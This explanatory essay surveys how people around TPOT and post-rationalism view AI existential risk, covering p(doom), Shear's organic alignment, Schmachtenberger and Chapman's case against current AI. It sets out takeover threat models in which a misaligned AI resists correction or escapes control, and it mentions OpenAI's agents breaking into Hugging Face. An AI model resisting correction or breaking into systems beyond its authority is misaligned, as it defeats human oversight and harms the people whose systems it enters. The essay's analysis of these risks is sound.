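# Attitudes toward AI existential risk in TPOT and post-rationalism

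## What are TPOT and post-rationalism, and how does AI risk figure in them?

TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter", is a loose network of accounts and friendships that grew up on Twitter (now X). It has no membership list or stated purpose. It overlaps with post-rationalism, the outlook of people who learned from the rationalist community but think it neglects intuition, meaning, ritual or relationships. The rationalist community formed in the 2000s around a few blogs, above all LessWrong, whose readers wanted to reason better by studying probability and the ways human judgment goes wrong. Many of them also came to believe that a sufficiently capable AI might wipe out humanity. Anyone who drifted from that community into TPOT had almost certainly met the argument for AI catastrophe already, often years before ChatGPT.

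### The rationalists' fear of AI, and why some people left

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. He began blogging with the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias in 2006, and by 2009 he had his own site, LessWrong. In *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tara Isabella Burton describes saving the world from hostile AI as his chief interest, and his nearly 700,000-word *Harry Potter* fan fiction as his main way of recruiting people to the cause.

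The lessons in clear thinking served that cause too. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous critique of the post-rationalists, quotes the last of the Sequences, the essays on which Yudkowsky built the community. In it, he hoped that some readers would eventually give professional working hours to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He also complained that people donate to puppy pounds as easily as to the prevention of existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects).

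But Yudkowsky also promised his readers that they would benefit personally. He wrote to the New York rationalists that "through rationality we shall become awesome", and the anonymous critic thinks this promise is a large part of why people left. True beliefs don't reliably make a person successful. Where people compete, a winning method stops winning once rivals copy it, and saying unpopular true things hurts a person's social standing. In the critic's account, when the rewards didn't come, people turned to something that rewarded them sooner. A decade of outrage on social media then taught many of them to be quieter, more ironic and harder to pin down. This account is one opponent's interpretation of the 2010s.

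The people Burton interviewed instead emphasized, in her summary, that rationalists fixated on large, countable goals, such as more malaria nets or less risk from AI, at the expense of the parts of a good life that nobody can count. A former senior employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (an Oxford organization that tries to maximize the good people do with their donations and careers) told her his time there was the most exciting of his career, but he later came to feel that the effective altruism movement made people less vibrant and fitted them into "a slightly soulless bureaucracy of good-doing". Tyler Alterman, who also worked there, compared the experience to a vitamin deficiency. A man Burton calls Vogel, a pastor's son who had run a rationalist reading group, found what he was missing in Nietzsche, poetry and the occult. Others took up Tarot, meditation or Vajrayana Buddhism.

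That complaint could be entirely right even if the danger from AI is no smaller. Burton writes that people wanted to deal with their personal crises *alongside* global risks, but she doesn't report what odds any of them put on an AI catastrophe. The closest she comes is Vogel's remark that people feel alienated from history because they relate to it only through things like geopolitics or "trying to build the right kind of AI", which is about how people live, not how likely a catastrophe is.

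### An outlook, a theory and a network

Burton presents "postrationalists" and "TPOT" as two names for one subculture. Other writers distinguish between them, which is useful because readers can otherwise easily mistake one essayist's opinion of AI for that of several thousand other people.

Post-rationalism is the outlook, and it is vague. Yudkowsky joked in 2020 that its adherents were "way too post to have a shared thesis". The anonymous critic disagrees and, in *Why I'm Not A Postrat*, identifies a few recurring ideas: that it can be rational to believe what is useful over what is true, that there are no universal laws of thought, and, with a Buddhist flavor, that the rationalist worldview is too negative and too utilitarian. Only the last obviously bears on AI, since dread of extinction is a large part of what someone might find negative about the rationalists, but it is an objection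 only to their mood.

Metarationality is David Chapman's theory of when and how a formal system of reasoning fits a situation. Chapman is a writer with a PhD in artificial intelligence from MIT, according to Chapman's *About my sites*. A family that adds up its spending correctly is being rational in Chapman's sense. Asking whether the budget's categories suit the way the family lives is closer to metarationality. Matuschak's reading notes on Chapman's work, *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, define metarationality as the practice of negotiating the appropriate use of rationality in a given context.

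In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, Chapman lists a series of increasingly strong claims. He accepts that it is better to be rational than irrational, and that systematic methods often work and should be used where they fit. He reserves the word "rationalism" for stronger claims further down the list, which ends with the idea that a single master method guarantees the best result. In *Meta-rational practices* (2024), he writes that there can be no technical manual for metarationality. His theory by itself implies no particular view of AI, but he has written a book arguing that we can probably have a better future without it.

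TPOT is a Twitter network held together by who its members read and who they are friends with, according to Jacob Falkovich, a rationalist who belongs to it. His *Explaining the Twitter Postrat Scene* describes the network to skeptical LessWrong readers. Its members look down on partisanship and value being hard for outsiders to understand, and the posters with the highest status are often anonymous. More than 400 people came to its summer camp. He says that Chapman, Venkatesh Rao and Sarah Perry, the writers who shaped post-rationality about a decade earlier, have many readers in the network but are "not central at all" to it. He suspects that people on Twitter call themselves "postrats" mainly to annoy rationalists, many of whom are in the network themselves.

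Falkovich also calls the network a village without a mission, and adds that he does believe in the mission. Preventing an AI catastrophe has been part of the rationalist mission since the beginning, so a rationalist who is indifferent to it is expected to explain why. TPOT members can remain in good standing whether they care a great deal about it or not at all.

Rao gives the longer history in the preface to a collection of his tweets. He ran Ribbonfarm, a blog that some of these subcultures treated as a landmark between roughly 2014 and 2018. Perry, his co-blogger, instigated what people came to call postrat Twitter. TPOT appeared toward the end of that period and was, in Rao's words, "partly a descendant" of it. Its members then made Ribbonfarm part of their founding story, mostly because of Perry, though Rao finds the fit a little awkward. He has many friends in TPOT but calls himself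 a "distant uncle" rather than a member, largely because he felt a generation removed and "politically a world away".

The best single piece of evidence that AI catastrophe is a familiar topic in this network is a list compiled by a member. *tpot lore & canon* (christineist, 2024) covers the people, places and running topics that someone in the scene would be expected to recognize. "X risk", short for existential risk, is twenty-first of about ninety entries, and Yudkowsky, Chapman and effective altruism also appear. christineist warns that the list is only roughly ordered and doesn't represent the whole scene. It is good evidence that people in TPOT know the topic, but it doesn't show what they think about it, since an entry could be there because members worry about the thing or because they are sick of hearing about it.

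### The argument, and the number people attach to it

The case for existential risk from AI is roughly as follows. Companies may succeed in building a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee its alignment, meaning that its aims and conduct match what people intend or value. Staying switched on and controlling more resources would help it achieve whatever aims it had, so a misaligned system would have reason to resist correction. If it were also far more capable than the people trying to correct it, it would probably succeed, and humanity would end up dead or permanently without control of its future. This outcome could be avoided if technical barriers kept AI from becoming that powerful, governments banned the work, the systems turned out to have harmless goals, or people reliably caught and disabled the dangerous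 ones.

People often summarize their view as a "p(doom)", their stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The term began as rationalist shorthand and spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Many people give the number without a date or a definition, which makes it less informative than it looks. Isaac King points out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that it might mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that, if someone builds a superintelligence, we die shortly afterward; these probabilities could differ enormously.

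Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has published unusually detailed estimates that show how much p(doom) can depend on the definition of doom. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* gives his probability of an AI takeover as 22%. He puts 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and nearly half of that comes from causes other than takeover, such as more destructive wars. He puts 46% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future in the same ten years. Christiano could therefore honestly report a p(doom) of 20% or of 46%. *Taboo P(doom)* illustrates that two people can also give the same number when one has in mind humans "being stripped for their atoms" and the other a slow loss of influence in which no one dies and everyone may live quite well.

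Estimates can still be useful. One participant in the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* calls this ambiguity the biggest problem with the term, yet still thinks that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover needs a rough probability for that event. It is sensible to ask what event a number refers to before comparing it with anyone else's.

### Likelihood, feeling and conduct

Even a well-defined estimate of how likely a catastrophe is covers only part of someone's attitude, which also includes how they feel about the risk and what they do about it.

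Suppose Mira and Tom both think there is a 20% chance that AI will kill most people by 2100. Mira lies awake worrying about it and has left a design job to campaign for a halt to AI development. Tom thinks about it perhaps twice a year, much as he thinks about his own death, and builds products on top of the latest models for a living. People on Twitter would probably take Tom for a skeptic, even though he and Mira give the same odds. Their feelings don't determine what they do, either, since Tom could stay calm and still take a job in AI safety, and Mira could be just as afraid and do nothing about it.

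The parts do affect one another. If Mira lowered her estimate from 20% to 0.1%, she would have much less reason to campaign and would probably sleep better. But over a wide range of estimates, the effect can be weak. *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, by a campaigner for pausing AI, argues that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough to justify seeking a pause, and that differences above that level generally don't change what to do. Someone who accepts this might feel very different about life after moving from 20% to 80%, but still vote and donate in almost the same way.

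When someone in the scene makes a joke mocking "doomers" (people who expect AI to end in disaster), that is decent evidence that they find doomers irritating, but poor evidence that they have a low p(doom). Similarly, someone who quits an AI safety job from exhaustion may still think the danger is as large as ever.

### What the evidence can bear

Most evidence about these attitudes comes from individuals' essays, interviews and posts, and a few prominent writers are heavily overrepresented in it. Chapman and Rao have written at length, under their own names, on stable websites. According to Falkovich, they aren't central to TPOT, and many of the people who are central post anonymously and in fragments. A good part of the conversation is private, including the group chats, Discord servers and Zoom rooms that Burton mentions. She interviewed people who had a story about leaving something,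 which is reasonable for a portrait but makes her interviews a poor basis for estimating how common a view is.

There is also no agreed way to tell who counts. Know Your Meme's *Postrat-tpot*, a still unconfirmed entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, names Rao among the prominent people in the community, which Rao denies. The same entry reproduces a 2023 tweet by a TPOT poster called Vivid Void, who says the only criterion is that you "resonate" with the people there and what they're creating. Falkovich thinks three minutes of conversation is enough to tell. Chapman's place is also uncertain. Falkovich calls post-rationality partly a reaction to LessWrong and includes Chapman in it, but a commenter replies that Chapman has repeatedly said his work is no such thing. No count of members supports claims about what "most of TPOT thinks", and the boundary is too vague for them to have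 a clear meaning, unlike claims about what Chapman or Rao thinks.

Posts that look like jokes are also hard to interpret. Falkovich once tweeted that when QAnon believers talk about a cabal of pedophile elites they really mean the patriarchy, and that true feminists understand this. Three rationalist friends wrote to him angrily, complaining among other things that he hadn't marked it as a joke. He says he wasn't joking, but he didn't mean the sentence literally either. His point was that moderates make radical beliefs look respectable by insisting on a metaphorical reading, and that QAnon is the exception because nobody respectable does this for it. He guesses that 750 people would have read that as an essay, whereas 75,000 chuckled at the tweet. His friends misread it even though they knew him, and a stranger who comes across a one-line post about the end of the world has even less context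 for judging what the writer means.

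## Who in the scene takes the danger seriously, and what do they do about it?

Jacob Falkovich belongs to TPOT and believes in the rationalist mission, so at least one member of the scene takes AI catastrophe seriously. Emmett Shear, who is close to the scene, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, whose name its members would be expected to know, have explained their worry at much greater length, mostly in interviews.

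Worry about AI existential risk is weak evidence that someone belongs to TPOT, and it is getting weaker, so each person's tie to the scene needs separate evidence. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Casey Newton (2026) writes that existential risk was "once a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists" and describes how it became a topic of general discussion that September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that got 159 million views.

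### Emmett Shear

Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, said of Yudkowsky's case for doom on a podcast in mid-2023, "I buy the chain and the logic", and put his own p(doom) at "between 5 and 50" percent, according to 404 Media. He called this range his bid-ask spread (the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers want) and said it was wide because he was very uncertain. Good Morning America described the doom in his estimate as a massive AI-related disaster, which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

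404 Media also reported that Shear appears as a minor character in Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction. This is decent evidence that he is connected to the rationalists, but it doesn't make him part of TPOT, and christineist doesn't include him in the list of people and topics that members would recognize. It is safer to call him adjacent to TPOT.

He has an unusual reason for expecting AI to matter so much. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, a conversation from July 2025, he starts from the universal constructor, John von Neumann's idea of a machine that can build itself from a description of itself. Living things do this with DNA, which holds the description that the cell's chemistry uses to make another cell. Each copy can differ a little, some of the differences help, and life ended up covering the planet. Shear thinks language did something similar, because people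 can use words to describe and pass on behavior, including the use of words. Humans then took over, and other species came to depend on their goodwill. He expects AI models to become capable of making more AI models within our lifetimes, probably fairly soon, which would start the process a third time.

The host, Patrick McKenzie, isn't persuaded of the scale and thinks AI will probably matter about as much as the internet, which he ranks above medicine. Shear's comparison also rests on only two earlier cases, which he picked because they turned out to be enormous. It is a reason to take the stakes seriously, but we can't use it to judge whether the odds of disaster are closer to 5% or 50%.

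In 2023 Shear wanted AI development to slow down a lot but not stop. If the current speed was 10 and a pause meant 0, he wrote, "we should aim for a 1-2 instead", as Vice reported. That November OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and made Shear interim chief executive. Shear promised to make changes based on what he learned, including changes to the company's governance if necessary. Altman returned within days, and Shear posted that this outcome had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", according to Fortune (2023).

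Emmett Shear, who thought the chance of disaster might be as high as 50%, ran OpenAI and left almost immediately. His quick departure isn't good evidence that he didn't mean the number. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a rebroadcast of a late 2025 conversation, he says he had told OpenAI from the start that he would stay at most 90 days. He saw his job as finding the best person to run the company, and he would have quit anyway, because OpenAI wanted to build a great tool and he wanted to work on something else.

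### What Softmax means by "organic alignment"

Shear's alternative is Softmax, the company he now runs. Softmax's *scaling alignment* defines alignment between individuals in terms of shared fundamental goals. Organic alignment occurs when individuals who depend on one another also come to share the goal of the group's flourishing. The company's main example is the body, in which liver and muscle cells do very different work but both serve the health of the same organism. Families are another example, and Shear stresses that a family never finishes becoming aligned because its members have to keep renewing the arrangement.

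Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. That approach fails when the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter than whoever is in charge. Softmax calls it a "deceptive trap" because it works best on weak systems, where people need it least.

In the Cognitive Revolution conversation, Shear argues that a superhuman tool would be disastrous even if it obeyed perfectly. People's wishes are unreliable, but the harm they can do is limited for now because powerful people mostly rely on others to get things done. If a king goes mad, people eventually ignore or assassinate him. A tool that could carry out any order would remove this check, and Shear compares giving everyone such tools to handing out atomic bombs. He thinks the only good outcome is an AI that cares about people, partly because it would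 refuse a terrible request. He is happy for companies to keep building tools that are less intelligent than humans.

Softmax's plan for getting there has a few stages:

- Put many simple AI agents into game-like worlds where they have to cooperate and compete, and let them learn by trial and reward. Each agent has to work out what the others want and how its own behavior looks to them.
- Cover as many social situations as possible, including teams that form, break up and change the rules. Shear's model here is the language model, which learns from a huge range of text before anyone trains it for a particular job.
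- Check that small groups really do align, treat each group as a larger agent, and repeat at a larger scale until the agents can enter into this kind of alignment with humans.

Shear admits that this may not get very far. He says a digital creature that cared about people the way a dog does would be an incredible achievement, and suggests it could guard a computer against scams. He doesn't know whether an AI can ever reach a human level of care.

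This idea faces some serious objections. McKenzie immediately brought up cancer, in which a cell multiplies at the body's expense. The body is also an unusually favorable example, because its cells share nearly all their genes and usually die together, and neither is true of AI systems and people. Softmax's own definition requires mutual dependence, and it isn't clear what a superhuman AI would need people for. Families and nations are better comparisons, but some families have abusive parents and some nations have dictators.

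A more basic problem is telling real care apart from behavior that resembles it. Shear says the agents earn points by cooperating, so training could produce an agent that cares about its partners or one that is just good at earning points with others. The two might behave identically until the agent becomes strong enough not to need partners. An AI that is free to refuse terrible orders is also free to refuse correction, which is potentially fatal unless its care is real. The approach seems worth studying in small simulations, where mistakes do little harm. But the agents are meant to become more capable at every stage, so the tests for real care would have to improve at least as quickly.

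Outside opinion of Shear's approach is mixed. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, says he is increasingly excited about such approaches, though he grants they are easier to describe than to carry out. Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, an interview show about AI catastrophe, says he isn't convinced Shear's is likely to work.

### People the scene knows better

Aella, a writer known for her large online surveys, has a much stronger tie to TPOT than Shear does. "Aella polls" is the second entry on christineist's list. But that isn't evidence of how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is. Such polls are also a weak guide to what the scene thinks, since the respondents are just the followers who choose to answer.

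The same caution applies to roon, a popular anonymous account that is also on the list. He debated Shapira about AI doom and whether to pause development, in an episode that Labenz rebroadcast on The Cognitive Revolution as *roon's Heroic Duty*. According to *AI #154*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, roon posted in early 2026 that the "timeline to von neumann probes filling the heavens" was getting very short. Von Neumann probes are hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Read literally, the post is a prediction of extremely fast progress, which roon could find either terrifying or delightful.

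Schmachtenberger is a clearer case. He speaks about threats to civilization, and christineist puts him three places below "X risk". His subject is the "metacrisis", the idea that environmental damage, war and dangerous technology have common causes and make one another worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, a May 2023 episode of The Great Simplification, he and Nate Hagens discuss how AI adds to these risks and speeds up the process that produces them. In *What Might Have Been*, the blogger at How to Save the World summarizes the core of the reasoning, which is that billions of people pursue narrow, short-term goals and the combined result is disastrous.

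Schmachtenberger and Shear both think an obedient AI can still help to ruin things when the aims it serves are bad. Suppose ten companies fish the same sea, and each buys an AI that plans its routes exactly as asked. The catch goes up, the fish disappear years earlier than they would have, and no company can afford to hold back while the other nine carry on. Both men also have doubts about writing good aims down. A segment of Theories of Everything's *Ai Risks & The Metacrisis*, another long interview from 2023, equates the alignment problem with "finitely describing what's 'good'", and Shear says that rules imposed from above have never been enough to make anyone moral.

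Schmachtenberger has no well-known p(doom), and a single number would fit his view badly. For example, if AI speeds up an ecological collapse that then starts a war, it is unclear whether the deaths count as an AI catastrophe. The host who introduces AMP's *SURVIVING the God-Like Technology That Can Kill Us All* writes that both men have "absolute faith we will make it", and describes this as an active faith that requires everyone to help change the culture. This is the host's wording, and podcast hosts have reasons to end on an upbeat note.

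Schmachtenberger's visible response to the danger is to explain it, in conversations that run to three hours or more. If he is right about the causes, narrow technical fixes will keep failing, because competition will push people toward the next harmful use. But his remedy, changing the culture, takes decades, which would be too late if AI could escape human control within a few years. In that case, someone who accepts his diagnosis might still do better to work on alignment or regulation first.

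### How they differ from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Shear endorsed the book, saying it explains why the current path is "extremely dangerous" (Doom Debates, *Ex-OpenAI CEO Says AI Labs Are Making a HUGE Mistake*, 2025). When the host of the late 2025 conversation asked him why Yudkowsky was wrong, Shear replied that Yudkowsky wasn't wrong, and that if we build a superhumanly intelligent tool and try to control it, "everyone will die".

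The two statements are compatible because the later one is conditional, though it sounds far more confident than 5–50%. If building such a tool means certain death, Shear's overall probability of doom must be at least as high as his probability that someone builds it. So if he still holds his 2023 range, he thinks there is at most a 50% chance that anyone will. Yudkowsky's p(doom) is usually listed as above 95%, which leaves very little chance that the world takes another path.

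The main disagreement is over whether there is another path. Shear believes people could build an AI that they can know cares about them. His impression is that Yudkowsky accepts this would work in theory but thinks Softmax is crazy to expect to manage it, and Shear admits that Yudkowsky could be right. Soares gives his side in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview about AI systems that people "grow" instead of crafting and the "alien drives" that can result. Developers set up a process that rewards certain behavior, but they can't write the resulting motives by hand. Softmax's agents are also trained, so the company needs some reason to expect its process to produce the motives it wants, and the analogy with cells and families doesn't provide one.

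Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Shear calls a pause "totally unrealistic and silly" and wants to find a kind of AI that is safe to build, while Schmachtenberger focuses on the incentives and culture behind the AI race. David Chapman opposes AI for other reasons. Shear dismisses a pause without comparing its odds with the odds that Softmax solves alignment in time, when even a 10% chance of a halt might be better. Yudkowsky could also be right about organic alignment and Shear right about a pause, in which case neither of their remedies would work.

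Shear also sounds more cheerful. He calls alignment the most interesting problem in the universe, and describes a good future in which people and AIs live as fellow citizens, with an AI police force to catch the bad ones. If a competitor solves the problem before Softmax does, he says, "thank God". His cheerfulness probably comes partly from having a plan he believes in, and may also be partly temperament.

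### Should a believer stop saving for old age?

People often look at how others live to test whether they mean what they say about doom. In a comment on *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, a reader asks whether the choices of Ozy's interviewees suggest that they truly believe their stated timelines. Someone who expects the world to end shouldn't need a pension, and some people who work on alignment do pay as little as they can into theirs.

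Suppose AI has a constant 2% chance of killing everyone each year. The chance of surviving 30 years is then 0.98^30, or about 55%. The implied 45% chance of extinction is near the top of Shear's range, but the saver is still more likely than not to reach retirement. If savings grow by 5% a year after inflation, $100 becomes $432 for someone who survives, and multiplying by 55% gives an expected value of $236. In effect, the risk lowers the yearly return from 5% to about 2.9%.

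The table shows how the answer changes with the assumed risk. All the rows use the same 5% growth.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of reaching year 30 | Expected value of $100 saved now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $432 |
| 2% throughout | 55% | $236 |
| 10% for two years, then 2% | 46% | $199 |
| Equally likely to be 0% or 4% throughout | 65% | $280 |
| 10% throughout | 4% | $18 |

For retirement saving, how long a high risk of AI doom lasts matters far more than how high it is this year. In 2026 Shapira put the risk at 10% in the next year, or maybe two. A pension is still worth having if the risk then falls to 2% a year, but it is close to worthless if the risk stays at 10%. If $100 in a pension grows by 5% a year, its expected value drops below $100 once the constant risk exceeds about 4.8% a year.

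Being unsure of the risk strengthens the case for saving. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 4% has a 65% chance of reaching year 30, compared with 55% if they knew it was 2%, because a 0% risk raises the chance of survival more than a 4% risk lowers it. A person with a range as wide as Shear's could therefore save too little if they plan as though the middle of it were certain.

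Several other assumptions could change the answer:

- **When the money is spent.** Retirement isn't a single day. At a constant 2%, the chance of reaching year 40 is 45%, and for year 50 it is 36%, so the later payments are worth less.
- **What the catastrophe is.** If AI causes a war or a depression that most people survive, savings might become worthless, or they might be the only thing that keeps someone fed.
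- **What happens if AI goes well.** Everything might become so cheap that nobody needs a pension. On the other hand, AI might take most jobs while the owners of shares get rich, and then someone without savings would badly regret it.
- **What else the money could do.** A tax break or an employer's matching contribution could easily make up for a 2% yearly risk. A person with expensive debts, or one who thinks a donation now would noticeably reduce the danger, has a better reason to save less.

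The expected values also leave out how much worse one mistake is than the other. Someone who stops saving at 35 could be poor for 25 years if the world doesn't end, at an age when it is hard to earn more, whereas someone who saves and never reaches retirement has only missed out on things like holidays and a nicer kitchen. Even Zvi, who writes every week about people who fear that AI will kill everyone, called it "still wise to save for retirement either way" in a section heading of his newsletter in February 2026.

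For most people, a 2% yearly risk is a reason to save somewhat less, or to keep more of their money where they can reach it before they turn 65. Only a much higher risk that stayed high would justify saving nothing. Continuing to pay into a pension is therefore consistent with believing in the danger, as well as with having withdrawn from the subject.

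## Why does David Chapman think society is better off without current AI?

David Chapman wants people to shut down much of the AI that companies already run. He thinks current systems, or slightly improved ones, could cause disasters as bad as the world wars, so his case doesn't depend on superintelligence. Emmett Shear wants to build a safer kind of AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent a future kind. Chapman is at least as worried about the software that already determines what people see on social media as he is about future AI.

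Chapman's *Better without AI* came out in paperback at the end of December 2023, and the full text is free online. The website also has a technical companion called *Gradient Dissent*, standalone essays, and a news and commentary blog. Matt Arnold, who hosts a podcast of Chapman's writing, read the book aloud with Chapman's permission, and Arnold's *Fluidity* summarizes it chapter by chapter. Readers can follow the argument without knowing Chapman's theory of metarationality, though the theory probably explains why he worries so much about people relying on formal systems that nobody understands.

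### Disasters short of extinction

Chapman has in mind what he calls "moderate apocalypses", which stop short of extinction but are worse than a disaster that kills a few million people. The largest would match "our history's worst wars and oppressions".

Chapman thinks the people who study AI's dangers mostly neglect this middle range. AI ethics researchers look at harms like lending software that rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group, while AI safety researchers look at hypothetical systems that could kill everyone. He thinks skeptics are wrong to dismiss the first kind of harm as minor and the second as improbable, but he considers the middle range more likely than extinction and more consequential than unfair lending.

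One rationalist reader of the book wasn't so sure about the likelihood. If AI stays roughly as capable as it is now, disasters that most people survive are clearly the main worry, because it is very hard to kill everyone. If AI becomes far more capable than people, the outcomes could cluster at the extremes. A system that could start a world war against everyone's wishes might also be able to kill everyone, and an aligned system of the same strength could prevent the war. So Chapman's ranking depends partly on how capable AI will get, which he tries to avoid forecasting.

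The first moderate apocalypse Chapman describes begins when people can no longer understand what is going on. He expects AI to make important decisions that nobody understands, so that governments take drastic steps their leaders can't explain and companies lose track of the reasons for their own strategies. People might then sink into helplessness. They might also revolt against the machines and wreck systems they need to survive.

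Suppose a health ministry lets an AI divide its budget among 300 hospitals. For five years the results look better than before, so the ministry lays off most of the staff who used to do this work. Then the AI stops funding the only hospital in each of six towns, and the minister can't explain why. If the ministry accepts the decision, people may die for no good reason. If angry voters force it to switch the system off, nobody still at the ministry knows how to fund the other 294 hospitals.

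Another rationalist reader pointed out that the public doesn't understand most government decisions today either. That's true, but a journalist or a judge can usually find an official who knows the reason and press them for it. In Chapman's scenario, no such official exists. A government could do a lot to prevent this by keeping its staff, or by refusing to hand important decisions to software whose reasons nobody can check.

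### Power, with or without a mind

In many stories about AI doom, a machine pursues goals much as a person would. Critics reply that machines can't really want anything. Chapman thinks this dispute matters very little, because agency is a vague notion and taking the "real" agency out of the story doesn't seem to remove the danger. In the notes to that chapter, Arnold links to a video of white blood cells that look as if they have agency. A bacterium chased by a white blood cell is in the same danger whether or not the cell wants to catch it.

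Chapman warns against watching only for human-like agents, since an AI could do the same kind of harm in ways no human would. Venkatesh Rao also objects to treating AI as a mind, but he uses the objection to dismiss fears about AI.

Chapman fears new pools of power that nobody can check. He writes that superintelligence should scare us "only insofar as it grants superpowers". A brilliant program with no money, no internet connection and nobody who listens to it couldn't do much harm, but a fairly stupid one that picks the news for two billion people could do a great deal.

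Rationalists often expect power to follow from intelligence, and they use chimpanzees to explain why. Humans are smarter than chimps and have powers chimps can't imagine, so a machine much smarter than humans should have powers we can't imagine. Chapman replies that humans were no more powerful than chimps for hundreds of thousands of years. He says the technologies that made a real difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture and not because people had become innately smarter. He thinks the same is almost certainly true of the industrial revolution.

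The part about early humans is overstated. People had fire, spears and boats tens of thousands of years ago. By the end of the last ice age they had settled every continent except Antarctica and probably helped wipe out many of the largest animals. Chimps did nothing similar. Chapman is right that the industrial revolution didn't require better brains, but culture required brains that could learn, teach and combine ideas. If AI systems could do those things among themselves and pass each discovery to a million copies overnight, they could become powerful by the route Chapman describes.

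Chapman's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the history, is to pick out specific powers that an AI could plausibly gain and protect against the specific harms. Someone who worries that AI will empty bank accounts, black out cities or help to make a virus can work on banking security, the power grid and the screening of DNA orders without first settling what intelligence is or when superintelligence will arrive. Chapman thinks it is futile to ask when, because nobody can coherently describe what would arrive. The obvious weakness of this approach is that defenders can only protect against powers they have thought of, and the rationalists' central worry is that a superintelligence would find others.

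### How Mooglebook recruits people

Chapman gives the name "Mooglebook" to the engagement-maximizing systems of the big technology companies, blending names like Google and Facebook. These systems, known as recommenders, choose which posts, videos and ads each person sees. The companies earn money from the ads, so they train the software to keep people looking and clicking. Nobody has to intend any political harm for the following to happen:

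1. Posts that make people angry or frightened get more clicks, so the software shows more of them.
2. Politicians, journalists and ordinary users notice what spreads and produce more of it.
3. The most successful material hardens into new ideologies, complete with enemies to fight.
4. Some believers act on this offline, for example by hounding officials out of their jobs, and each fight provides more material to post about.
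5. Courts, universities and newspapers lose the people or the public trust that they need to work.

The software recruits people in the sense that millions of users write the material and act on it for free. Chapman thinks we are already at war with these machines. Scenarios in which AI degrades critical institutions until they collapse seem to him "not just likely, but well under way", and he thinks it may already be too late to shut down the systems responsible. Text generators make this worse because a company can use them to produce the provocations as well as choose among them. Chapman describes how this could lead to a world war. He thinks social collapse of this kind could conceivably end in extinction but would more likely resemble the dictatorships, genocides and wars of the twentieth century.

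Chapman doesn't mean all his scenarios to be equally believable. One rationalist reader found the second detailed scenario absurd, then learned in the next chapter that Chapman had made it absurd on purpose. The same reader wasn't fully convinced by Mooglebook but took it much more seriously after reading the book.

Some commenters on chavenet's *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), a post about the book on the community site MetaFilter, were much less impressed. One accuses Chapman of an "overly-online view of human behavior" and of underestimating how well people adapt. Another complains that he counts web advertising, corporate behavior and various social ills as AI. A third wonders whether capitalism is the root of the problem, since companies collect all this data to sell ads.

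Calling recommenders AI is reasonable, because they learn from huge amounts of data and even their makers can't fully explain their recommendations. The question about advertising is harder for Chapman. In 1994, Rwandan radio stations helped to incite a genocide without any recommender. That supports his view that media can contribute to a disaster of this size, but it also shows that AI isn't necessary for one. A company that replaced its recommender with human editors would also still profit from outrage.

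To make the case against AI in particular, Chapman would need to show how much worse things get when software picks the posts. The first two steps in the list are easy to believe, but the fifth is a much bigger claim. Countries where nearly everyone uses the same few apps differ enormously in how well their courts and newspapers work. This variation makes general collapse look far from inevitable, though it doesn't rule out a slow effect that is worse in some places than others.

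### Seven things to do about it

Chapman recommends seven kinds of action, aimed variously at the public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organizations, funders and governments:

- End digital surveillance, because harmful AI depends heavily on databases of personal information that companies collect online.
- Develop computer systems that are secure by design and make them mandatory, because break-ins are a major source of power in many AI doom scenarios.
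- Mistrust machine learning, and avoid, regulate and replace it where possible, because he considers it incurably unreliable.
- Use science and engineering to find out what specific AI systems do and what the specific risks are.
- Spurn artificial ideology, meaning the viral political beliefs that recommenders have unintentionally helped to create.
- Recognize that current and near-future AI is probably net harmful, and shut it down instead of hoping that someone can make it safe.
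- Give AI a bad public image, so that companies no longer gain prestige by funding it.

Some of these are useful even to someone who thinks the rest of the book is wrong. Better security protects hospitals and banks from ordinary criminals, and people can start on it at home. Fluidity's *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023) links to consumer guides to online security and an FBI notice that recommends installing an ad blocker. Chapman's reasons for putting security near the top of his list have also become easier to see since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

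The security expert Bruce Schneier recommends Chapman "on scary AI", though Schneier is calmer about where AI is heading. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) regrets signing a group statement about the danger and expects to see new security risks coming long before they arrive. He does worry about AI and robots that act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", flaws that let an attacker into every system of one type at once. For example, if someone finds a flaw in the software of a popular self-driving car, every car of that model is at risk. Chapman's second recommendation would help against class breaks, whoever the attacker is.

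Chapman's plan for bad publicity has held up less well. He assumes that most of the money for AI research comes from advertising companies, and that they may mainly want to look good, so embarrassing them could stop the funding. But companies now sell AI directly to millions of customers and other businesses, and a product that makes money can survive a lot of bad press.

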